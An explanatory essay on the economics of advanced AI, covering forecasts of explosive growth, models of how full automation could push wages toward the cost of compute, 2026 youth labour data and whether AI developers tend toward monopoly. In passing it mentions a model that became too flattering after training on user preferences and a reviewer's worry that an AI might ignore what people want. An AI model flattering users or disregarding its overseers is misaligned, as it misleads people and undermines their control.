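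Roodman did not take 2047 as a forecast. Inventions take time to spread, which prevents a true infinity, and people change their behavior when circumstances change. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his model projected a collapse instead of an explosion. He also cited a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, which projected, evidently tongue in cheek, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has halved since. Roodman took the infinities as a sign that human development is unstable. He thought that if the long-run pattern continued, some kind of economic explosion would follow, most plausibly through AI.

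### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Davidson tried to explain why the world had left Roodman's curve. In his full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he called an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines have always been accumulable. People were too until about 1880, because more food allowed more children to survive. The larger population then had more ideas about how to grow food. Ideas make this loop powerful because everyone can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own building and workers but can use the first factory's designs, so doubling the factories, the workers and the stock of ideas more than doubles output.

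Around 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. More output then made people richer without increasing their number, and income per person in the leading economies settled into growth of about 2% a year. AI that could replace workers would let output expand the supply of labor again, because firms could spend their profits on more AI systems, which could also produce new ideas. Davidson therefore expected growth to accelerate again if such AI arrived, though it would need to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories.

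He had another argument that does not depend on ancient history. Economists built many of their models to explain steady growth since 1900, and most of these models produce explosive growth if capital can replace labor, for the reasons Aghion and his co-authors had worked out. He added that even readers who trust no growth model know that growth has risen greatly before and have little basis for ruling out another rise.

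Davidson's headline estimate was at least a 10% chance of growth above 30% a year by 2100. His own best guess, in an appendix, was about 30%, and most of the uncertainty in it concerns AI rather than economics:

- He gave a 45% probability that AI able to do a remote worker's job would arrive by 2080.
- If it did, he thought there was an 80% chance that it would tend to produce explosive growth.
- He gave a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would stop it anyway, so the chance of explosive growth given such AI is $0.8 \times 0.75$, or 60%.
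- Multiplying by 45% gives 27%, and other causes, such as computer simulations of human brains, add about a point.

He admitted that he had done very little research on bottlenecks, the subject economists pressed him on hardest. He also thought slower growth was quite possible, with at least a 25% chance that the world economy would take about 50 years to double.

Economists had seemed far more certain. In the survey that Davidson thought the most comprehensive, they forecast on average that income per person would grow 2.1% a year until 2100, and every respondent was at least 90% confident that growth would stay below 5%. But the survey showed them data only for the twentieth century and did not ask about explosive growth or AI. It is evidence that economists expected the recent trend to continue, but much weaker evidence of what they would expect if machines could do all the work.

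### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy asked outside economists to comment and linked to their reviews. Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, called the report balanced but thought growth of 30% very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise was conceivable. Jones replied that the ratio depends on a poorly known starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the same reasoning would make a hundredfold rise conceivable too. He thought the only convincing lesson from history was that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

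He also asked readers to imagine income per person growing 30% a year, which would make people about 700 times richer in 25 years (Jones rounded this to 1,000). Average American income is now only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Such growth would also require building new infrastructure very quickly, and owners and workers in the industries it destroyed would try to stop it.

His main objection was bottlenecks, including Baumol's cost disease. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but agriculture now makes up only a couple of percent of American output. Self-driving cars could replace every driver without shortening anyone's commute, which would require inventing a faster vehicle.

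Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to wrongly dismiss 3% growth. That is a good reply to the claim that 30% growth is impossible, but it doesn't help estimate how probable it is. Davidson also argued that the world could become much richer without inventing anything exotic. If everyone consumed as much as people who spend a million dollars a year, average income would be 100 times higher, which takes 18 years at 30% growth. This is less convincing, because much of what the rich buy is other people's time and well-located land, and machines cannot make more of that land. In a later online exchange, Davidson agreed that two of the reviewers, including Jones, gave explosive growth a much lower probability than he did.

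Anton Korinek began *Comments on GWP Growth* by asking "growth in what?" Gross product counts what people consume and the capital goods they invest in. Most of what an AI system uses, such as electricity and maintenance, counts as an intermediate good and is left out of the total. Korinek imagined an island of humans who sell oil to an island of AIs. The AIs' economy nearly doubles every year. The humans enjoy the AIs' services, but these are a small part of what they buy and energy keeps getting more expensive, so human output grows only modestly. Human output could even fall if AI raised energy prices enough. Korinek called rapid AI progress alongside human stagnation one of his central scenarios, and said that Davidson's framing left it out.

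Korinek also doubted that long-run growth follows a law anyone can extrapolate. He pointed out that organisms stayed tiny for billions of years and then grew to the size of dinosaurs, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that some animal would eventually grow large enough to reach the moon. Davidson accepted the point and revised the report to say that every growth model may be missing something important.

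Paul Gaggl, in *Comments from reviewer*, had fewer doubts about explosive growth, at least for a few decades. He calculated that 30% growth would take 46 years to raise average income per person to $4 billion a year, his rough estimate of the most that even Bill Gates could spend. At 2% it would take more than 600 years. He questioned the point of growth beyond that level. He also asked why people assumed that humans would stay in charge if AI was producing the new ideas, since an AI might at some point have the idea of ignoring what people want.

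### The most important century and the speed of takeoff

Karnofsky had prompted Davidson's investigation, and in 2021 he used it in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his own blog. He argued that the present may be the most consequential period in history, partly because growth at the current rate must end fairly soon by historical standards. At 2% a year, the economy would be about $3 \times 10^{70}$ times its present size in 8,200 years, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Karnofsky thought AI able to automate scientific research could end this steady growth by setting off Davidson's loop of ideas and machines. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100.

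The arithmetic shows that the present growth rate cannot last, but it is as consistent with a slow decline over the next thousand years as with an explosion. Davidson's report supports Karnofsky's claim better, but only by showing that economic theory does not rule out explosive growth. The estimate that AI will arrive this century came from other work, mainly Cotra's.

In 2023 Davidson modeled how much warning people would get if AI were to transform the economy. He defined "takeoff speed" as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could do them all. The model rests on effective compute, which is the computing capacity used to train an AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. As companies spend more on training, and as chips and algorithms improve, effective compute rises and AI can do more tasks. Some of those tasks are in research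 on chips and algorithms, so AI speeds up its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues later tried to measure this feedback.

Suppose AI that does every cognitive task needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that does 20% of them. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, closing the gap takes four years. If automated research raises that growth to thirtyfold, it takes 2.7 years. Davidson's median estimate for closing the gap was about three years. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* said his models showed that AI capabilities would likely improve 1,000-fold within one year at some point in the following 15 years.

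Three years would be very little time for a government to redesign its tax system or for a generation of workers to retrain. But the estimate depends on how much compute full automation would need and how much less 20% automation would need, and nobody has measured either directly. The estimate is also about what AI could do, and firms and regulators may take much longer to put it to use.

### Testing the objections

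Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined the arguments more systematically in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They weighed nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that nobody yet had grounds for high confidence. Open Philanthropy also funded this work, and Davidson commented on drafts, so it was not a fully independent check on his report.

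One of their arguments is that a workforce of machines could grow much faster than a human one. In the growth formula for an economy where machines do every task, the output of a unit of capital becomes an AI worker's yearly output divided by the cost of building it. If an AI worker produces $50,000 a year, 25% of output is invested and 20% of the machines wear out each year, the workforce grows 30% a year when an AI worker costs $25,000 and only 5% when it costs $50,000. At $100,000 the workforce shrinks. Cheap hardware therefore matters as much as capable software. The formula also assumes that the supply of electricity, buildings and tools grows as fast as the number of machines that use them.

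Physical limits could undermine that assumption. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, called both Davidson's report and the Epoch review useful thought experiments with limited methods. He cited the historian Ian Morris, who pointed out that even ordinary growth of 3.5% a year would make the world economy about 30 times larger in a century, and that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to reach that size by scaling up the current economy. At 30% growth, the economy would reach the same size in 13 years. Limits on total resources might still leave room for a decade or two of explosive growth, so the time needed to build mines, power plants and factories looks like the more serious constraint. Davidson noted that some biological populations grow by more than 30% a year, but unlike economies, they can do so without planning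 permission or new electricity grids.

Regulation could stop the process earlier. Davidson answered that governments would have enormous incentives to remove obstacles, and that one permissive country would be enough. That is true, but one country would take a long time to transform the world economy. If it started with 1% of world output and grew at 30% a year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, it would need about 20 years to reach half of the total. During that time it would depend on other countries for materials and markets, and they might object to what it was doing. Erdil and Besiroglu left open how strong the regulatory response would be. Economic theory seems less useful for assessing this objection than the others, since the response depends on whether governments see rapid automation as an opportunity or a threat.

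People may prefer humans for some services however good robots become, and Davidson gave the example of carers. If 90% of spending went to services that only people could provide, and these did not expand, an automated sector growing at 30% would add just three percentage points to overall growth. This could well keep gross product from exploding, but machines would still produce 30% more every year, including in weapons or research. The preference would protect some human jobs but do much less to limit the power of whoever owns the machines.

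Because ancient data are poor, Davidson conceded that growth might have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE. The best independent support for an acceleration comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120, though five cases cannot exclude other explanations. If the ancient data turned out to be worthless, Roodman's curve would lose its basis, but Davidson's argument from models of the period since 1900 would be unaffected.

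In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy cited the steady growth of the American economy through electricity, chemistry and computers as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Besiroglu answered that AI is different because it could substitute for human labor. Their disagreement is therefore about whether AI will leave people anything essential to do, which growth data from before AI cannot settle.

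### Who gets the income, and who holds power

Roodman and Davidson both treated world output as a single quantity. Ten years of 30% growth would make average income almost 14 times as high, and the average would rise by the same amount even if every extra dollar went to the richest 1%. Davidson said that explosive growth would not necessarily be good, since this depends on its effects on human welfare. Gaggl, rather than Roodman or Davidson, wrote about inequality leading to social unrest and coups, and about whether governments should steer inventors toward technology that helps workers or let machines replace workers and redistribute the gains.

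Economists soon filled much of the gap on income. Korinek and Philip Trammell, who had both reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, wrote a survey that covers growth and the division of income together. They found that using AI to produce goods typically speeds up growth and lowers labor's share of income. They issued the survey as a working paper in October 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

Power received less attention, although Karnofsky had already mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons in his 2016 definition. In 2025, Davidson co-wrote a paper on how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup. A deliberate seizure of power is a different danger from citizens gradually losing their bargaining power because nobody needs their work.

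## How wages could fall to the cost of compute

Most people live mainly on their wages, so faster growth helps them only if it raises their pay. In an early paper on AI and inequality, Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz studied "worker-replacing" progress, in which machines take over people's jobs instead of making people more productive at them. They argued that such progress redistributes income by giving innovators a surplus and by changing the prices of labor and other inputs. Later economists have studied what would happen to wages if machines could do everything. They mostly agree that workers' share of income would become very small, but disagree about whether wages would rise or fall.

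### A worker's value in compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the NBER conference on transformative AI, Restrepo (2025) defined AGI as the knowledge needed to turn compute into any kind of useful work. That includes physical work, since computers can control machines. He assumed that each kind of work will eventually take only a finite amount of compute, and that the world's stock of compute will grow without limit.

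He also separated bottleneck work from what he called supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes enormously expensive. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, moving goods and keeping infrastructure running. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or design, can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suspected that academic economics is supplementary.

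To see how wages could fall to the cost of compute, suppose an economy needs paperwork and repairs, and its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. A worker can do one unit of either in a year. Machines need one unit of compute for a unit of paperwork and four for a unit of repairs.

| Compute per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
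| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 36 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 396 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

With no compute, people split their time between the two tasks. As compute grows, machines take over the paperwork and everybody moves to repairs. Repairs then become the scarce input, and the wage doubles. At four units of compute per worker, repairs are so valuable that machines are worth using for them too. From then on, a person who does a year of repairs saves four units of compute, which can produce one unit of output elsewhere, so the wage stays at one unit of output however rich the economy becomes.

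Restrepo proved this for any production function with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

$$Y = A\Big(Q + \sum_s C_s H_s\Big).$$

Here $Q$ is the stock of compute, $A$ is the output from one unit of it, and $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$. $C_s$ is the compute needed to replace one of them at the most compute-intensive work that the skill allows. The contributions of compute and labor to output now add together, and the wage is $A\,C_s$. People in supplementary jobs that machines have not taken over earn less than that, because firms would otherwise replace them with compute.

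Better algorithms do not necessarily lower this wage. If they halved the compute needed for every kind of work, a worker would save half as much compute, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the wage would stay the same. The wage depends on how much more compute one task needs than another. If repairs took 10,000 units of compute instead of four, the wage would level off at 50, a hundred times its starting value.

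Philip Trammell points out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that if a robot could do a person's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, that kilowatt-hour would be worth a great deal. The owners of power plants would grow rich, but this alone would not make workers poorer. He was answering the many people who expect that nobody would pay a decent wage for work a robot could do with so little electricity.

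### How small the labor share could get

If there are $N$ workers and each is worth $C$ units of compute, their share of income is at most

$$\frac{NC}{Q+NC}.$$

If replacing one worker requires $10^{16}$ operations per second, the low end of Restrepo's range for the human brain, then replacing 4 billion workers requires $4\times10^{25}$. If the world has that much compute, labor's share is 50%. With ten times as much it is 9%, and with a thousand times as much, $4\times10^{28}$, it is 0.1%.

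These figures depend on a guess about how much compute it takes to replace a person. At the high end of the range, $10^{18}$ operations per second, workers would still get 9% of income when the world has $4\times10^{28}$. The figures also apply only to an economy in which machines already do all the bottleneck work, so they don't describe today's labor share. The 50% case requires 40,000 times current computing capacity, which Restrepo put at $10^{21}$ operations per second. Reaching that level would take about 41 years at the pace he gave for 1980 to 2007, when capacity rose tenfold every nine years, or about 15 years if capacity doubled every year.

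### Why average wages might rise anyway

Restrepo argued that average wages would end up above their pre-AGI level even as the labor share vanished. He reasoned that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so the group must be worth at least as much in the AGI economy as in the zone. In the example, people could always go back to earning 0.5, so their wage never falls below that.

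But the comparison is with an economy that has no AI at all. Suppose AI can do paperwork for many years before it learns to do repairs, and compute has meanwhile grown to 396 units per worker. People do all the repairs and earn about 10. When machines learn to do repairs, output jumps from 20 to 100 and the wage drops to 1. That is still twice the pre-AGI wage, but about a tenth of what workers earned just before. Restrepo himself noted that wages adjust gradually if firms are waiting for compute, but if firms are waiting for better algorithms, people can suddenly lose much of their income when their last protected task is automated. He called helping workers share these risks a central policy question.

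The argument also assumes that people in the zone need only each other's labor. Workers need tools too, and in Trammell's model owners can put capital into either tools for human workers or fully automatic factories. If the factories become more productive, owners move capital out of tools until both uses earn the same return. When tools and labor are equally important in the human sector, each doubling of the factories' productivity halves the wage. People can still build more tools, but whoever finances them wants the return that the factories pay. Wages rise in the model if the technology behind the tools improves as fast as the technology behind the factories.

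Restrepo acknowledged that his proof fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. He thought the damage would be limited, since AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Wages and the income from land and similar resources would also still rise together, he added, which helps people who own such resources. Benzell and Fradkin were less sure in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their economics podcast. Benzell compared the zone to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest and cut wood, and objected that a powerful AI might take the wood first. Even so, he thought there was about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

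### When automation outruns investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found that wages could collapse well before machines can do everything. In their model, tasks differ in how much compute they require, and each year machines can do slightly harder ones. A unit of capital does as much as a worker at any task that machines can do, and tasks complement each other, so output needs all of them. While many tasks still require people, labor is scarce and earns more than capital. Eventually so few human tasks remain that some people have to work on automated ones, and from then on a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

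The turning point depends only on the amount of capital per worker. With ten units per worker, it comes when machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. In one of their examples, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the turning point. The fall is steep because the whole workforce crowds into the few tasks machines can't do.

More capital postpones the turning point, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. In the economists' main calibration, the capital stock can grow 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow 2% a year. Wage growth peaks at 18% a year when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and drops to 6% when they take over 15%. If they take over more than 18% each year, automation outpaces investment, and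 wages fall to the return on capital and stay there.

Korinek and Suh also simulated three cases of much faster automation, and in the first two no human tasks remain at the end:

- If full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before it is complete.
- If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult human tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

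With the paper's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5 in both full-automation cases, while output goes on to grow 18% a year. Trammell objected that the final wage depends on an arbitrary choice. Korinek and Suh held one parameter of the production function fixed while making machines perfect substitutes for people, and holding another fixed could give any wage, high or low. According to Trammell, a discussion with Korinek confirmed that nothing in particular justified the choice. What the paper shows about the race between automation and investment is therefore more useful than the size of the wage fall.

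### Scarce land and the limits of innovation

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guessed that within 20 years wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below what a person needs to stay alive, and within 100 years a two-in-three chance. Even then, people could live on investments or government support. In the short run, he worried that AI workers would multiply faster than the railroads, factories and power grids they need. World computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge project. In the long run, he worried about resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land and energy.

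In Barnett's model, output depends on labor, capital and a fixed amount of land. If land has a weight of 10%, and the workforce (people and AIs together) and the capital stock both grow a hundredfold without better technology, the wage falls by 37%. To keep the wage steady while both inputs grow 30% a year, productivity would have to rise about 2.7% a year. More generally, the wage rises if productivity growth exceeds land's weight times the growth of the other inputs. Restrepo's main result corresponds to a land weight of zero, and Barnett's long-run forecast corresponds to a positive weight with productivity growth close to zero.

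By this measure, wages are a long way from subsistence. Someone who now earns 20 times the subsistence minimum would fall below it only after labor and capital had grown ten-trillion-fold, or about 22,000-fold if land had a weight of 30%. Trammell thought natural resources were a weak drag on wages for now, because they receive only a small share of income.

But people need land to grow food, and the same equation implies that a wage would rent much less of it. If the workforce grows a hundredfold, land rent also rises a hundredfold relative to wages, and neither new capital nor general technical progress changes this. If the land needed to grow a worker's food costs 1% of his pay today, it would then cost all of it. Farmers could prevent this by growing much more food per acre, or governments could reserve land for food. Otherwise, workers could become unable to afford necessities while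 output per person is still rising fast.

The timing looks doubtful, though. Expanding the workforce a hundredfold would take about 400 billion AI workers. At $10^{16}$ operations per second each, they would need four million times the computing capacity that Restrepo reported, which would take about 22 years to reach if capacity doubled every year. Barnett's odds for the next 20 years are therefore plausible only if AI workers need much less computing capacity or physical capital is severely scarce.

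Korinek and Suh found that a fixed supply of resources could lower wages even when automation is slow. They repeated their slowest scenario, in which 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and gave minerals a weight of 10% in output. Wages peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years people earned the same as machines. Scarce minerals reduce the return on new capital, so investment eventually stops and automation catches up with capital accumulation.

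Innovation pushes wages up. When Korinek and Suh let AI automate research as well in their model, output and wages both rose without limit, even after people had become interchangeable with machines. Restrepo's equations give a milder result. If compute grows 20% a year and each doubling of technology makes further progress four times as hard, technology improves 10% a year and wages rise with it. Output grows 30% a year, so the labor share still falls toward zero.

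Barnett replied that innovation has physical limits. His arithmetic was much like Karnofsky's, with growth of 1% a year multiplying productivity by about $10^{129}$ over 30,000 years. Once innovation slows, competition would push wages down to the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Wages therefore can't rise forever, but a century of 1% growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7, which is nowhere near any such limit. Barnett thought wages might well keep rising for many years after AGI.

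### Comparative advantage

People who expect human work to keep its value often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain if each specializes in what it can make by giving up the least of other goods, even if one partner is better at everything. Barnett accepted the principle but pointed out that it guarantees only that the partners are better off trading than not trading. Someone willing to work for almost nothing can always find a job, and comparative advantage is consistent with a wage too low to buy food.

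Restrepo added that the larger partner need not specialize. When one country is much bigger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. In the paperwork and repairs example, with 396 units of compute per worker, people have a comparative advantage in repairs and do only repairs. But if machines did only paperwork, output per worker would be 20 instead of 100, because the amount of paperwork done would grow while the number of repairs stayed the same.

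With specialization, workers would earn about 10 instead of 1. A law that reserved repairs for people would therefore raise wages tenfold and cut the economy's output by four-fifths. Korinek and Suh found a similar trade-off in their 20-year scenario. A government that slowed automation from the fourteenth year could keep wages growing exponentially, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

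### Work that people want from people

Some human jobs might survive without legal protection because customers prefer a person. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Benzell gave an example with an unusually strict requirement for a human, a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver pieces to a member of the priestly families, but Fradkin could easily imagine a virtual priest collecting the money.

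Restrepo thought the human touch mattered less than people suppose. He asked whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch, and argued that enough compute can make up for its absence. In the slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, he conceded that people value art and sport for the human performance. But these performances compete with AI-generated entertainment, and even an art form that everyone valued infinitely would sustain growing wages for only a few people.

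Wages depend on whether spending on human services keeps up with income. If people always spent 10% of their income on services that only humans could provide, labor's share could not fall below 10%, and wages in those services would grow as fast as the economy. If people wanted only a limited number of concerts and dinners, wages would level off. Neither Restrepo nor Korinek and Suh measured which case is more likely.

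Physical work might also be automated later than office work. Robotics researchers have long observed that perception and movement, which people find easy, take machines far more computation than arithmetic or logic, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, added it to Restrepo's framework by giving cognitive and physical work equal weight in output. In his example, compute grows 22% a year and a physical task takes ten million times as much compute as a cognitive task. Machines take over the cognitive work after about 12 years, which cuts labor's share to 50%, and the physical work after about 92 years, which cuts it to zero.

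Restrepo had already let the cost of automation differ from task to task, although Bara presented this as a correction of Restrepo's assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate. Bara adds the possibility that some physical bottleneck can't be automated at any cost. Only that, or a permanent ceiling on compute, would keep labor's share above zero forever. His dates also depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If it doubled every year instead, the 92 years would shrink to about 27. Still, a delay of several decades would matter a great deal to people working today, and their wages would rise during it because physical work would be the scarce input.

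### Can a falling labor share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026) gave a more optimistic reply in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They proved that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. They then estimated that the actual share was above that level in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share (for example, from 58.4% to 57.8%) would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They attributed 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

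Autor and Kausik's result is good evidence against treating every fall in the labor share as a loss for workers, but it doesn't extend to full automation. In the simple task model with ten units of capital per worker, cutting the labor share from 60% to 50% raises the wage by 7%. Further cuts add almost nothing, because the wage peaks when the share is about 46%. By the time the share reaches 10%, the wage is almost two-thirds lower than it was at 50%. Autor and Kausik's result describes the range where the wage rises as the labor share falls, and the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe happens after the peak.

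If the labor share falls because companies gain market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too, with no offsetting gain. They also warn that if workers own little capital, a falling labor share could increase inequality and destabilize democratic governments.

### The labor market in 2026

By late 2026, researchers had found signs of trouble for some young workers but no general fall in employment. The best-known evidence, from the payroll company ADP, appears in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to that of other young workers, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The decline was mostly in the number of jobs, with little effect on pay, and was concentrated in occupations where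 AI automates work instead of assisting the people who do it.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data to June of that year. They found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy, but the gap for young workers in exposed occupations had reached 19%. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name*, employment of young workers had fallen about 11% in the most exposed occupations since November 2022 and grown about 10% in the others. The 19% is the gap between these two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81) and does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI. The earlier 16% was calculated differently, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast the gap widened.

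The economists do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they control for education, the gap shrinks by about half and is only weakly significant. It comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have not been leaving or losing their jobs more often than others, which they would be if firms were firing them to make way for AI. The Chinese commentator 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, noted two more of the paper's caveats, that part of the gap predates widespread use of generative AI and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys. Critics have proposed other causes, and Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates.

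Statistics Canada found even less evidence of an effect from AI. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* compares the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in occupations with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in those where AI could most easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs did drop, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and the study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi suggested that firms might have hired too many people during the pandemic.

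The lack of a general effect is evidence against a collapse already under way, but we can infer little from it about a later one. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise until machines can do more than 80% of tasks, so a healthy average wage would be normal for most of the transition. A shortage of entry-level openings in a few occupations is roughly what early automation might look like, but a weak market for young workers after a hiring boom would look much the same.

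## Whether a few AI companies could capture the gains

If machines take over most work, the number of people who collect the income will depend partly on how much competition AI companies face. Economists have therefore asked whether the market for the most capable AI tends toward monopoly. Writers on AI risk had already asked whether the first developer of very advanced AI would gain power over everyone else. These are different questions, because a market can be competitive and still leave one developer with a dangerous lead.

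### Why one company might serve the market most cheaply

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at lower cost than two. If $C(Q)$ is the cost of producing a quantity $Q$, the condition is

$$C(Q_1+Q_2) < C(Q_1)+C(Q_2).$$

Railroads are the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second track between the same towns costs about as much as the first and may carry no extra freight. AI models have a similar cost structure. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, its best model in 2023, but answering each additional question cost very little. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a 2024 report in which the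 research organization RAND saw traits of natural monopoly in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

Data could also help a leader stay ahead. Customers' questions and reactions help a developer improve its model, which attracts more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop and finds that competition survives unless the feedback is strong enough, relative to how quickly data go out of date, to tip the industry toward a single firm. A company with more revenue can also outbid its rivals for advanced chips and experienced engineers, which are both in short supply.

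A developer's own AI might widen its lead as well. If a company is four months ahead and its AI systems let it progress 50% faster than its competitors, it would be ten months ahead after a year. The strength of this feedback is uncertain, but it would favor the leader even in a market large enough to pay for many training runs.

### How Korinek and Vipra's assessment changed

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (September 2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly. At the time, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and OpenAI had most of the sales. Fourteen months later, 16 AI labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and several of those models were free to download. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition.

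Korinek and Vipra used ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers. OpenAI's top model was 37 points ahead of Google DeepMind's, so users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. They would prefer it to the answer of the fourth-ranked model, from Anthropic, 58% of the time. When products are such close substitutes, each firm gains customers by undercutting the others, until prices cover only the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding, which they took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

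They studied costs and market conditions rather than building a formal model. They assumed that training is expensive, that each use is cheap, and that the same model can serve many industries. They concluded that these economies of scale and scope might still concentrate the market later. The dangers included a market that tips toward a single firm and vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their study, mentions growing incentives for AI developers to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products.

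Bertrand competition pushes prices down to marginal cost, which leaves nothing to pay for training, so investors must expect better margins later. Korinek and Vipra noted that the rewards could be astronomical, because a company that built AGI would have the entire economy as its market. They expected control of that market to bring social and political power too.

### Goldstein and Salib's case against natural monopoly

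Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the market can support several AI developers because training costs are small relative to its size. They give rough figures of $1 billion for a training run and $5 billion in running costs, against more than $10 billion in revenue.

They add that imitators can catch up cheaply. The training cost of a given level of performance halves about every eight months. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, excluding the research behind it. Performance also rises slowly with computing power. If doubling a model's performance takes a thousand times as much training compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches 79% of the leader's performance. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly argues that the scale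 of training gave no company a lasting advantage.

Goldstein and Salib don't think user data will protect the leader either. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever produced correct ones. Progress therefore depends on engineers who can design good problems and practice environments. Training too heavily on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became too flattering.

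To show what competition might lead to, they imagine a world economy that grows 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion and a profit margin of 1%, about the same as a grocery store. Together the companies earn $400 billion, or 0.06% of world output, and wealth inequality may be lower than today. With margins of 50%, the companies would earn $20 trillion, or 3% of world output.

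This is a good argument against treating AI developers like railroads, but it doesn't quite show that AI isn't a natural monopoly. By Goldstein and Salib's own figures, one company could serve the market for $6 billion, while two that each trained a model would spend $7 billion in total, so the market meets the textbook condition for a natural monopoly. They do show that duplication costs only 17% more, which may be a small price for competition.

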